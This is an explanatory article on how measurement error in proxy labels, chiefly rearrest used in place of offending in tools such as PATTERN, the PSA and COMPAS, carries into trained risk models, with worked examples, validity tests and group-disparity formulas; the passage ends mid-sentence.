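# How measurement error in a proxy label propagates into models trained on it

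## What a proxy label is and how a model learns from one

A proxy label is a recorded outcome used in place of an unrecorded one that matters more. People who build predictive models routinely use proxy labels because a model needs thousands of past cases with known results, and the result its users care about is often not recorded in any of them. The model then learns to predict the proxy. The usual tests of a model do not establish whether it also predicts the outcome users care about.

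Under the First Step Act of 2018, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores people in its custody with PATTERN, a tool that adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and similar items. People in the lower risk categories can earn time credits towards early release faster. The National Institute of Justice, whose consultants created PATTERN, says its purpose is to assess a person's risk of engaging in crime after release. But no agency keeps a list of who engages in crime, so PATTERN instead predicts "general recidivism", which the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines as any return to federal custody or any rearrest within three years, including arrests for drunk driving but not other traffic arrests. By that definition, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women released in fiscal year 2019 recidivated,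 but nobody knows what share of those released committed an offence.

The name of an outcome sometimes hides the substitution. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide whom to release before trial. One of its outcomes was "new criminal activity", which the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) then defined as an arrest. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the project that now supports the tool, calls the outcome "new criminal arrest". The event is still an arrest, and the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a citation or summons as one, but the newer name makes it clear to judges that the score refers to arrests.

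*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate offending rates for subpopulations, but calls the same task "essentially impossible" for individuals. The surveys therefore cannot provide the individual labels that training needs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, hold that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That is a little too strong for whole populations, where survey estimates exist.

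Proxy labels are also used outside criminal justice. Health systems choose patients for extra care using models that predict medical spending as a proxy for medical need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses this case alongside rearrest. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on people's choices between answers, as a proxy for answer quality.

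### Two outcomes and the error between them

The target outcome, Y, is what the model's user wants to know, here whether a person committed an offence within three years. The proxy label, Y′, is what the data records, here whether the police rearrested that person. Measurement error is any difference between the two. With yes/no outcomes, it takes only two forms, an offence without an arrest and an arrest without an offence, and each has its own rate. The detection rate s is the probability of a positive label when the target outcome occurred. The false-label rate f is the probability of a positive label when it did not occur.

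The table below follows 1,000 released people. The counts are invented, with s = 0.50 and f = 0.02.

| | Rearrested (Y′ = 1) | Not rearrested (Y′ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended (Y = 1) | 200 (s = 0.50) | 200 (1 − s = 0.50) | 400 |
| Did not offend (Y = 0) | 12 (f = 0.02) | 588 (1 − f = 0.98) | 600 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

A researcher who works from arrest files sees only the bottom row and cannot tell from the numbers 212 and 788 how to split them between the rows above.

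The detection rate s is measured per person rather than per offence. Somebody who commits thirty thefts gives the police thirty chances to make an arrest, so s is higher for that person than for somebody who commits one, even if the police solve every theft with the same probability. Wrongful arrest is only one source of f. A person whom the police arrest after release for something done years earlier also gets a positive label without a new offence. The 2018 PSA definitions exclude such cases by counting only arrests for offences allegedly committed while on release. Some analyses set f to zero for convenience. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) do this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, which leaves what they call "hidden recidivists" as the only label errors, but they concede that the assumption is implausible in practice.

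Measurement error is random when it pushes the label up as often as down and is unrelated to the characteristics of the case, like a clerk's typing errors in a column of hospital bills. It is systematic when it pushes the label mostly in one direction or varies with some characteristic of the cases. Systematic error in a label is called label bias, and more data does not average it out. Error is differential when its rate varies between groups or with other characteristics, for example when s is 0.5 in one district and 0.3 in the next. The usual example is drug offences in the US. Fogliato and colleagues cite survey evidence that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, they add, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor. The label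 used by a single tool can therefore have quite different errors for different types of offence.

Random measurement error can bias a model when the label is yes/no. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write that if measurement adds only random noise, then with enough data a model's parameters converge to the values that correct measurement would have given. That holds for quantities such as spending, where the error on any case can go either way. An error in a yes/no label can go only one way, down for someone who offended and up for someone who did not. So even if the police missed offenders purely at random, the misses would be concentrated among the people most likely to offend, and the labels would understate high risks by more than low ones. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a similar result from Gruber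 and colleagues, that errors that are not systematic at the level of the individual can still bias the model that learns from them.

### What training converges on

Supervised learning fits a function to examples, each of which pairs some inputs X (age, past convictions, conduct in prison) with a label. A loss function measures the gap between the model's prediction and the label, and training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss. Two loss functions are standard for risk scores. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and label. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

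Take 100 people with identical inputs, 30 of whom have the label 1. The model has to give all of them the same score, c. The total squared loss is

30(1 − c)² + 70c²

and the total logarithmic loss is

−30 log c − 70 log(1 − c).

Setting the derivative of either to zero gives c = 0.30, which is simply the average of the label in that group. Repeat this for every combination of inputs and the best possible model is

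E[Y′ | X],

the average of Y′ among cases with inputs X. Real training only approaches this. It needs enough data, and a model flexible enough to follow the pattern. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues skip the approximation and define a trained risk model as this average, which is a fair idealisation of what developers are aiming at.

The calculation never uses Y. Suppose that, of those 100 people, 30 offended and the police caught all of them, or that 60 offended and the police caught half. Both scenarios produce the same training file, the same model and the same score of 0.30. That score is the correct rate of offending in the first scenario but half the correct rate in the second. A better algorithm or ten times as much data of the same kind would not help distinguish the scenarios, because both produce the same data. Distinguishing them requires something from outside the file: a survey,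 a better measurement for some of the cases, or a defensible assumption about s and f. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, remark that fitting a regression to the proxy "implicitly equates" it with the outcome of interest. Developers who do this without discussing measurement error are therefore still assuming that the error doesn't matter.

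The same argument applies to PATTERN, although its score is a sum of points and not a probability. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the developers built and validated the tool on people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2015, using rearrest data from a three-year follow-up. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to construct a reconviction label instead. The 2024 review suggests that such a label might reduce part of the tool's overprediction of risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. A reconviction label would still be a proxy. Requiring a conviction should lower f, but it also lowers s, because every offender whom prosecutors decline to charge becomes a missed case.

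### Why good test results say little about the target

Developers usually judge a risk score by its calibration and its AUC. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. A well-trained model estimates E[Y′ | X], the average label for people with features X, so it is almost automatically calibrated against that label, and a good calibration plot mainly confirms that the training worked. If the label is arrest, and police arrest half the offenders in the 20% band and nobody else, then 40% of the people in that band offended.

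Checking calibration group by group does not help if the detection rate differs between groups. Suppose a 20% band contains two groups, and the police detect half the offenders in one and four fifths in the other, again with no false arrests. The rearrest rate is 20% in both groups, so the score passes, even though the offending rates are 40% and 25%. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants, was biased against Black defendants. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated, and *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) agrees that it was. But the outcome in that test was rearrest, and the same paper points out that the reliability of rearrest as a proxy for reoffence remained unclear.

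AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. PATTERN's AUC values, based on each person's last assessment before release, run from .745 to .776, and the 2024 review calls the tool "a strong and valid predictor" of recidivism. That is true for recidivism as the review defines it, but the AUC values are flawed as evidence about offending, because the group "without the outcome" includes everyone who offended and was not caught.

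Fogliato and colleagues worked out how much this could matter for COMPAS. Its AUC against rearrest is about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. If another 5% of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the AUC against reoffending for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, which would raise the white reoffence rate to the rate observed for Black defendants, the range widens to 0.51 to 0.84, from almost useless to very good. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases in which the hidden offenders all have the highest or all have the lowest scores among people with no rearrest. The true AUC is probably between those extremes, and it may well be above 0.69, since hidden offenders with high scores would mean that the tool ranks people better than the arrest data suggest.

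Testing these tools against rearrest may also overstate how well they predict re-offending. Criminal history, a main input to all of them, is a record of contact with the police. People in heavily policed places are arrested more often both before and after the prediction, so past arrests predict future arrests partly because of policing, and this raises the model's measured accuracy. *The Progression of Disparities* notes that a higher arrest rate means a higher probability of rearrest "but not necessarily a higher risk of re-offending". Similar problems arise outside criminal justice. *proxymate* (2026), which draws on industrial and scientific uses of proxy outcomes, warns that even a proxy strongly correlated with the primary outcome can give systematically biased estimates, with confidence intervals that misstate the uncertainty.

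### Faults that resemble label error

The common diagnosis "biased data" is not very useful because it covers faults that need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag describe two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He tries the same fix and collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector was trained on an unrepresentative sample, which new cases can repair. The hiring model was trained on human ratings as a proxy for qualification, and each new record had the same error in its label.

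PATTERN's revalidation excluded 2,424 people, 5.7% of those otherwise eligible, because their first prison assessment did not follow the current policy. Most of them had entered custody before September 2006, so the accuracy figures are based on a sample with few people who had spent a very long time in custody. This sampling issue is separate from how well rearrest measures offending.

Inputs can also contain errors when the label is correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. A model with a correct label can partly compensate for a bad input, because it learns from training how that input relates to the real outcome. It can't correct for a wrong label this way. Terms vary between authors. *ProbLog4Fairness* uses "measurement bias" only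 for inputs, while Suresh and Guttag use it for both inputs and labels. In much of the fairness literature, "proxy" also means an input that reveals a person's group, as a postcode can reveal race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses the word in that sense. In its experiments, biased labels harmed fairness more in datasets with strong proxies among the inputs, and had no significant effect in the COMPAS data, where the proxies were weak.

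Selective labels are a different problem, in which someone's decision determines which cases have a visible outcome. The PSA's outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released, because a person in jail has no chance to skip a court date. The missing defendants are not all high-risk. In a validation for Fulton County, APPR found that nearly 40% of detained defendants scored 1 or 2 on the six-point scale for failure to appear, the low-risk end. If judges detain people for reasons that the data do not contain, such as a threat made in the courtroom, then released and detained defendants with the same score differ in their real risk, and a model trained on the released defendants will misjudge the detained ones even if every label it learned from was accurate.

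Careless data coding can turn selective labels into label error. The PATTERN review excluded people who left prison with an active detainer (a request from another authority to take custody of them) and people known to have died within three years. Many of them would have had no rearrest on record, and coding them as successes would have given them good outcomes that nobody had observed.

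## Testing whether the label measures the intended outcome

Evidence of how much a label differs from the target outcome has to come from outside the training data. The easiest way to start is to write down the target outcome, the decision it serves, and every step between an event and its record.

### From event to record

A description of the intended outcome is specific enough to compare with a label when it includes the conduct, the period and the decision. For a judge deciding on pretrial release, "Will this person commit a violent offence before trial?" is specific enough, but "risk to public safety" isn't. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, sets a standard for criminal justice risk tools in *Requirement 1*. Under that standard, the right objective for pretrial detention is to predict an offence that would justify detaining someone, not an arrest for any offence.

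Missed court dates, which the same document discusses, show that a label's validity depends on the decision it is used for as well as on the label itself. A defendant who flees and a defendant whose bus did not come both get the label "failure to appear". The label is a poor measure for a judge deciding on detention, who needs to predict flight. It is close to perfect for a clerk deciding whom to send a reminder, since the clerk needs to predict missed dates whatever their cause.

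For crime, the steps from event to record look like this.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Legislators, who define the offence | The definition covers conduct that is irrelevant to the decision |
| Report | The victim, a witness, or an officer at the scene | Victims fear reprisal, expect no help or think the matter trivial (lower s) |
| Police response | Commanders who assign patrols, officers who investigate | Officers search some districts and neglect others (s varies by place) |
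| Arrest | The arresting officer | Police fail to identify the offender (lower s) or arrest the wrong person (higher f) |
| Charge | The prosecutor | The prosecutor drops a case against a guilty person (lower s) or charges an innocent one |
| Conviction | A judge or jury, or a defendant who pleads guilty | A court acquits an offender (lower s), or an innocent person pleads guilty |

The share of events that reach the next step varies widely by offence. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks US households about crimes against them, including unreported ones. The police learned of 60% of violent crimes other than simple assault, 75% of motor vehicle thefts and 25% of other household thefts. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police then cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes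 and 17.4% of reported property crimes, by arrest or by "exceptional means" such as the death of a suspect. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates suggests that about 29% of serious violent crimes and 5% of property crimes end in a clearance. These figures are rough because the years differ and the survey leaves out homicide and crimes against businesses. They are also shares of offences, so they understate s for people who offend repeatedly.

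Most drug offences go unreported because neither the buyer nor the seller calls the police. Detection therefore depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search.

### Evidence for and against arrest as a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, assembled the checks that social scientists apply to measurements of things nobody can observe directly. Reliability means repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity means the result is right. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, each a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these checks to language models that grade text.

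One example of poor reliability is a New York teacher whom a model scored on changes in pupils' test results. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For arrest, reading the same police file twice doesn't test reliability. A retest would need the same conduct to happen again under different conditions, and the nearest substitute is to compare years. In the victim survey, the share of robberies known to the police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. If those changes are real, the detection rate could have changed a lot without any change in what offenders did. Both changes are statistically significant, but the 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, and it is hard to believe that victims' reporting habits changed so much in opposite directions within a year.

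Arrest has face validity, meaning that it looks like a plausible measure of offending, but this is weak evidence that it measures offending well. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares the face validity check to a significance test, because failing it rules a measure out but passing it is not enough to show that the measure is valid.

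Content validity is much harder to achieve, because the label must cover everything in the target and nothing else. COMPAS's developers defined recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which omits undetected crimes and includes false arrests. How much this matters depends on the offence. Partnership on AI contrasts marijuana possession, where arrests are a notoriously biased record of use, with bank robbery, which banks almost always report. But even a complete count of bank robberies doesn't identify the robbers, as a label for individuals must. A yes/no label also ignores differences between offences, since shoplifting and armed robbery both count as 1.

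Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, only helps if there is separate evidence that those measures are valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other arrest-based tools, giving a false sense of security because the tools share the same fault. A useful comparison needs data from outside the justice system, such as victims' descriptions of offenders in interviews or people's admissions in confidential surveys.

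A measure has discriminant validity if it varies with other things only as much as the target does. Medical spending failed this test in a study by Obermeyer and colleagues that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. Only 18% of the patients whom a spending model selected for extra care were Black, although racial gaps in health would suggest the opposite pattern. The researchers could confirm the fault because they also had data on patients' actual health, which differed between Black and white patients with the same predicted costs. Arrest also varies with race and neighbourhood, but there is no comparable record of offending, so nobody can tell directly how much of that variation reflects differences in offending.

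The health comparison is also an example of predictive validity, which means that the measure predicts something related to the target that played no part in constructing the measure. This is different from a model's accuracy on new cases. (Hypothesis validity is similar, and means that the measure supports well-founded hypotheses about the target.) For arrest, it would be ambiguous evidence of validity if arrests predicted later self-reported delinquency. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* describes a study that used data on 500 Pittsburgh boys from age 7 to 28. Each arrest or conviction was associated with higher later levels of antisocial attitudes, antisocial behaviour and delinquent friends, controlling for demographics, school performance, parenting and neighbourhood. If that association is causal, even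 a mistaken arrest would predict later delinquency, because the arrest would have helped cause it.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach include it because measurements shape how people understand the thing measured. Officials who read an arrest-based score as a measure of criminality may start to equate "often arrested" with "dangerous". This is the least convincing test of measurement on the list, since a label can be accurate even if people use it harmfully. The harm can still be a good reason to reject the label for a particular decision.

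### A statistical test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the discriminant requirement into a hypothesis test. The analyst picks a "permissible" outcome, which is a reasonable proxy for the target, and an "impermissible" one, such as race, which the model should not predict. The two outcomes may be somewhat correlated. The model fails only if the analyst cannot show that it predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one.

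The test compares losses. For person i, let

Δᵢ = (loss on the impermissible outcome) − (loss on the permissible outcome).

The null hypothesis is E[Δ] ≤ 0, meaning that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. Before computing the losses, the analyst uses a separate part of the data for Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that converts the model's score into a probability of each outcome. The scaling is needed because a model trained to predict grades may produce a score that contains a lot of information about race without being close to the probability of being white. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by absolute size, gives each rank the sign of its difference, and adds them up. If the total is large and positive, the analyst rejects the null and the model passes. With several permissible outcomes, the analyst instead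 ranks the losses within each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest loss. Analysts who test several models or outcomes apply Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the chance of any false pass.

Coston first applied the test to law school data. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender (p ≈ 0) because it predicted gender less well than any permissible outcome for 45.7% of students. It failed for race (p ≈ 1), which it predicted better than any permissible outcome for 91% of students. Without Platt scaling, it would have passed for race as well.

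For COMPAS, the permissible outcome was rearrest within two years, which Coston adopted only for illustration. The scores failed the comparison with being under 25 (p ≈ 1). They also failed the comparison with race, where the p-value of 0.0255 was just above Holm's threshold of 0.025, but an appendix table lists that comparison as a pass with p near zero. The race result is therefore best treated as undecided.

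A failure is formally inconclusive because the procedure limits false passes but not false failures. A small sample can cause a false failure, and so can the way the loss function is calculated, which is a more serious problem. Platt scaling converts an uninformative score into the outcome's overall frequency. With logarithmic loss, that gives an average loss of 0.69 for an outcome that half of people have, but only 0.25 for one that 93% have, which is the share of students recorded as white in the law school data. The less evenly split outcome therefore appears better predicted even if the score contains no information about it.

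One of Coston's additional tests seems to show this. The impermissible outcome was being in the highest family-income category, which covers about 8% of applicants. The model could barely predict it (AUC 0.54), yet its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of applicants, about the same share as fall outside the top category. Coston calls passing the test "necessary but not sufficient" for validity, but the income result suggests that passing isn't strictly necessary either.

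Failures are still informative when read alongside AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is. The law school model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on, so the failure for race points to a real problem. A second version, trained to hide race, lowered the AUC for race to 0.64, close to its 0.65 for bar passage. It still failed, with p ≈ 1, but this failure is much weaker evidence of a problem. For COMPAS, the AUC was 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so whatever the p-value, the scores rank people by youth almost as well as by rearrest. After a failure, Coston advises gathering more evaluation data and, if the failure persists, re-examining the choice of outcome before adjusting the model.

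Passing the test is evidence against one specific alternative, but it does not establish that the permissible outcome measures the target. A bad label can even make the test easier to pass, because a model has a lower loss on arrests if it has learned where police patrol. The test should come after the check on content validity, to catch models that have learned something obviously wrong.

### Comparing candidate labels

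The developer of a crime model can choose among several records, each with different gaps.

| Label | Offences it misses | False labels | Available for individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Those that people forget or hide | Exaggeration, misunderstood questions | Only for survey participants |
| Victim survey | Homicide, drug offences, crimes that victims do not mention | Victims' mistakes about events or offenders | No, it does not name offenders |
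| Arrest | Unreported and unsolved crimes | Wrongful arrests, arrests for earlier conduct | Yes |
| Charge | Also cases that prosecutors drop | Fewer than arrest | Yes |
| Conviction | Also acquittals, and cases still open when follow-up ends | Fewer again | Yes |

Surveys don't rely on police records, but they have measurement errors of their own. In 2024 the US government randomly split its victim survey between an old and a new questionnaire. The old one gave 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people and the new one gave 28.7, which is 23% more (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). Only 53% of eligible households completed interviews in 2025. Confidential self-reports can supply a label for each participant, but people have a reason to lie once their answers affect their release. Surveys are therefore more useful for checking arrest labels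 than for replacing them. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* uses them this way, dividing each subpopulation's arrests by a survey-based arrest rate to estimate its offences.

A stricter label, such as the reconviction label planned for PATTERN, lowers f but also lowers s. If charges and convictions count only people whom the police first arrested, each step can only remove positive labels, so neither rate can rise. In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 released people offended. Suppose, using invented rates, that prosecutors charge 70% of the arrested offenders and half of the people arrested by mistake, and that courts then convict 80% of the charged offenders and a third of the people charged after a mistaken arrest.

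| | Arrest | Charge | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels among 400 who offended | 200 (s = 0.50) | 140 (s = 0.35) | 112 (s = 0.28) |
| Positive labels among 600 who did not | 12 (f = 0.02) | 6 (f = 0.01) | 2 (f = 0.003) |
| Wrong labels in total | 212 | 266 | 290 |

The conviction label is correct for 98% of the people it marks as offenders, compared with 94% for the arrest label, but it makes 78 more errors overall. Convictions are better for a developer who wants examples of people who almost certainly offended, while arrests give a closer estimate of how many people will offend. Neither label removes differential error, and the conviction label adds a new source of it if prosecutors in one district drop more cases than those in another. All of these labels also assume that a person appears in the record as an offender, which is not true of records that list victims and perpetrators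 together.

### If every label is flawed

Defenders of risk tools can reply that no label is perfect and that judges without a tool also rely on arrest records, so a proxy should be compared with the real alternatives rather than with an ideal. This is a good argument, and for some offences evidence supports it. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* cites research suggesting that police are, overall, at least as likely to arrest white violent offenders as Black ones. A label that counts only violent arrests is therefore easier to defend against claims of racial bias than one that counts every arrest. Partnership on AI acknowledges similar findings for some crimes in some places, but still recommends explicitly correcting the data, even if the correction turns out to be small. Some of its members oppose the tools altogether because they doubt that anyone could collect enough data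 to make and check such a correction.

This argument supports using an imperfect label whose errors are known, but it doesn't justify treating arrests as crimes or choosing a broad label when a narrower one fits the decision. Rearrest data alone also can't settle the comparison between models and judges, because the data favor whichever is better at predicting what the police will do.

The alternatives also have to include making the decision without an individual prediction. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures raises concerns serious enough to create a presumption against it. On their view, beating another flawed predictor would not be enough to overcome that presumption. Reminders of court dates, for example, improve appearance rates, and a court can send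 them to every defendant without predicting who will fail to appear.

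## Tracing how label error reaches the predictions

A model trained on a proxy label estimates how often that label is positive among people with the same inputs. The true risk, the detection rate and the false-label rate determine that frequency, so anyone who assumes values for the two rates can work out how far a score is from the true risk.

Let p(x) be the true risk for people with inputs x, meaning the share of them who have the target outcome. A fraction s(x) of those who have it get a positive label. The remaining share, 1 − p(x), do not have the outcome, but a fraction f(x) of them get a positive label anyway. The score p′(x) that the model learns is the sum of the two contributions:

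p′(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x)) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x))p(x)

In the invented example of 1,000 released people, of whom 40% offended, s was 0.50 and f was 0.02. The formula gives 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.212, which matches the 212 rearrests. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula in different notation and assumes throughout that s(x) is greater than f(x). If the two rates were equal, the score would be f(x) whatever the true risk, and the label would contain no information about the target.

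Even a small false-label rate f can account for much of the score when true risk is low. Raising f by one percentage point adds 1 − p points to the score, while raising s by one point adds p points. For someone with a true risk of 5%, s = 0.50 and f = 0.02 give a score of 4.4%, of which false labels contribute 1.9 points. Setting f to zero for convenience is therefore least safe in low-risk populations.

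### Constant error rates

If s and f are the same for everyone, a plot of the score against the true risk is a straight line. With s = 0.50 and f = 0.02, true risks between 0 and 100% become scores between 2% and 50%. The score equals the true risk p only at p = f/(1 − s + f), which is 3.8% here. It overstates risks below that point and understates risks above it.

The line slopes upwards as long as s exceeds f, so the ranking stays the same. An agency that fills 100 programme places from the top of the list would choose the same people as with perfect labels. The model's measured AUC would still be wrong. In this example, an AUC of 0.80 against offending would appear as 0.71 against rearrest.

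Label error changes the threshold a court needs. A court that meant to detain everyone with a risk above 50% would detain nobody if it applied that threshold to the scores, since no score can exceed 50%. To detain everyone whose true risk is above t, it would have to set the threshold at f + (s − f)t, which requires knowing the error rates. Menon and colleagues identify one exception, which is that a 50% threshold selects the same cases as it would with correct labels if each case's label is equally likely to be wrong in either direction and is wrong less than half the time. This holds even if the error rate varies from case to case. Arrest labels are far from meeting the first condition, because police miss offenders much more often than they arrest people who did nothing.

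### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose everyone in two groups has a true risk of 20% and no non-offender is labeled an offender. Police detect 30% of the offenders in group 1 and 45% of those in group 2. The model gives group 1 a score of 0.30 × 20% = 6% and group 2 a score of 0.45 × 20% = 9%. A member of group 2 with a true risk of 13.3% would score 6%, the same as a member of group 1 with a true risk of 20%.

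Within each group the ranking is still correct. Across groups, a member of group 1 outranks a member of group 2 only if the group 1 member's true risk is more than one and a half times as high. A fixed threshold on the score therefore means a different threshold on true risk in each group:

| Threshold on the score | True risk needed in group 1 (s = 0.30) | True risk needed in group 2 (s = 0.45) |
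|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 9% | 30% | 20% |
| 15% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 100% | 66.7% |

With the threshold at 9%, an agency would supervise people in group 2 with a 20% risk but not people in group 1 with a 29% risk. At any threshold above 30%, it could not select anyone in group 1, even someone certain to offend.

Which group is harmed depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to detention or supervision, members of group 2 face these at lower levels of risk. If it leads to extra medical care, the group whose needs are under-recorded misses out, as Black patients did under the spending model. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* uses that case to argue that an algorithm can worsen racial disparities without using race.

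### Why removing group membership may not help

Dropping the group variable equalizes the two groups' predictions only to the extent that the other inputs do not reveal the group. In the example, if the groups are the same size and the other inputs contain no information about membership, the model gives everyone 7.5%, halfway between 6% and 9%. That is still far below the true 20%, but it is the same for both groups. Suppose instead that inputs such as postcode identify a person's group with 90% probability. People who appear to belong to group 2 then score 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 6% = 8.7%, and people who appear to belong to group 1 score 6.3%. Dropping the variable narrows the gap from 3 percentage points to 2.4.

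*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers the general case. The gap a model inherits from label bias equals the difference between the groups' average label errors, multiplied by how much the inputs change the probability of belonging to one group rather than the other. In the example, that is 3 points × 0.8 = 2.4 points. The result assumes that label error is unrelated to the inputs within each group.

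Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. The model received text embeddings of each applicant's CV, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation, but not the applicant's gender. A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

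Gender was still easy to recover from the embeddings. A model predicting it had an AUC of 99.6%, and switching an application's names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women among the top-scoring 20% of applicants fell to almost nothing. This bias is extreme, a five-point gap on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17, but the women's share fell steeply well before b reached 2.5. Removing the gender cues before computing the embeddings reduced the AUC for gender only to 81.3%.

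A gap between men's and women's scores does not prove that the labels are biased. With b at zero, the same model scored male versions of applications about 0.6 points lower than female versions, though with a wide margin of error. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings omit something that is relevant to admission and correlated with gender, so the model uses gender cues in its place. The disparity almost disappeared when they trained models on a broader set of inputs.

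*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* shows that the effect of label error in one group depends on how well the inputs predict group membership. Its experiments changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for one group in the training data and left the test data unchanged. In an income dataset where the inputs predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, changing 20% of women's favourable labels widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of favourable cases that the model identifies) from 0.08 to 0.21. Changing all of them widened it to 0.55. In the COMPAS data, where the AUC for race is only 0.69, the gap hardly changed, but the model identified fewer favourable cases in both groups, much as everyone in the two-group example scored 7.5%.

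### Error rates that vary with an input

The detection rate can also depend on an input that does not define a group of interest. Suppose that everyone's true risk is 20% and no non-offender is labeled an offender, but police detect 20% of offenders in the districts with the fewest patrols and 60% in the districts with the most. The model's scores then range from 4% to 12%, and the number of patrols appears to be a strong risk factor although it is unrelated to offending in this example. The model has treated differences in detection as differences in risk. The training data would look the same if detection were constant and offending rose threefold with patrols.

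Medical records show the same pattern. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some positive cases have labels, points out that whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on their socioeconomic status and the severity of their symptoms. A model trained on diagnoses can therefore use signs of wealth to predict illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose statistically significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, and interprets these as signs of heavy health care use. Frequent visits to doctors give patients more chances to get a diagnosis.

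The effect on the ranking depends on how detection and risk are related. If the people most likely to offend are also the easiest to catch, the scores exaggerate relative differences in risk but keep everyone in the right order. The order can reverse if high-risk people are better at avoiding arrest. For example, someone with a 40% risk of offending and a 30% chance of detection scores 12%, while someone with a 30% risk and a 50% chance of detection scores 15%.

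Menon and colleagues prove that label errors also leave the ranking unchanged under broader conditions. Roughly, the error rates must depend on a case only through its true risk, and errors must be most common for cases with a risk near 50%. These conditions could hold for human annotators who struggle with borderline cases, but they fit policing poorly, because two people with the same risk can live in districts with very different numbers of patrols.

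### What more data can and cannot fix

More data make the estimate of p′(x) more precise. In group 1, where the score should converge to 6%, an estimate from 100 people has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, which falls to 0.24 points with 10,000 people and 0.024 with a million. The true risk is 20%, so the 14-point error from label bias is the same at every sample size.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a related limit for models that output a yes or no instead of a probability. They measure how much information the label gives about a case by its "relative signal strength":

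(p′(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), or zero if that is negative

Suppose a share ε of cases may have a signal strength no greater than some value κ. In the worst case, any method that learns from n noisy yes/no labels will have an error rate above the best achievable one by at least

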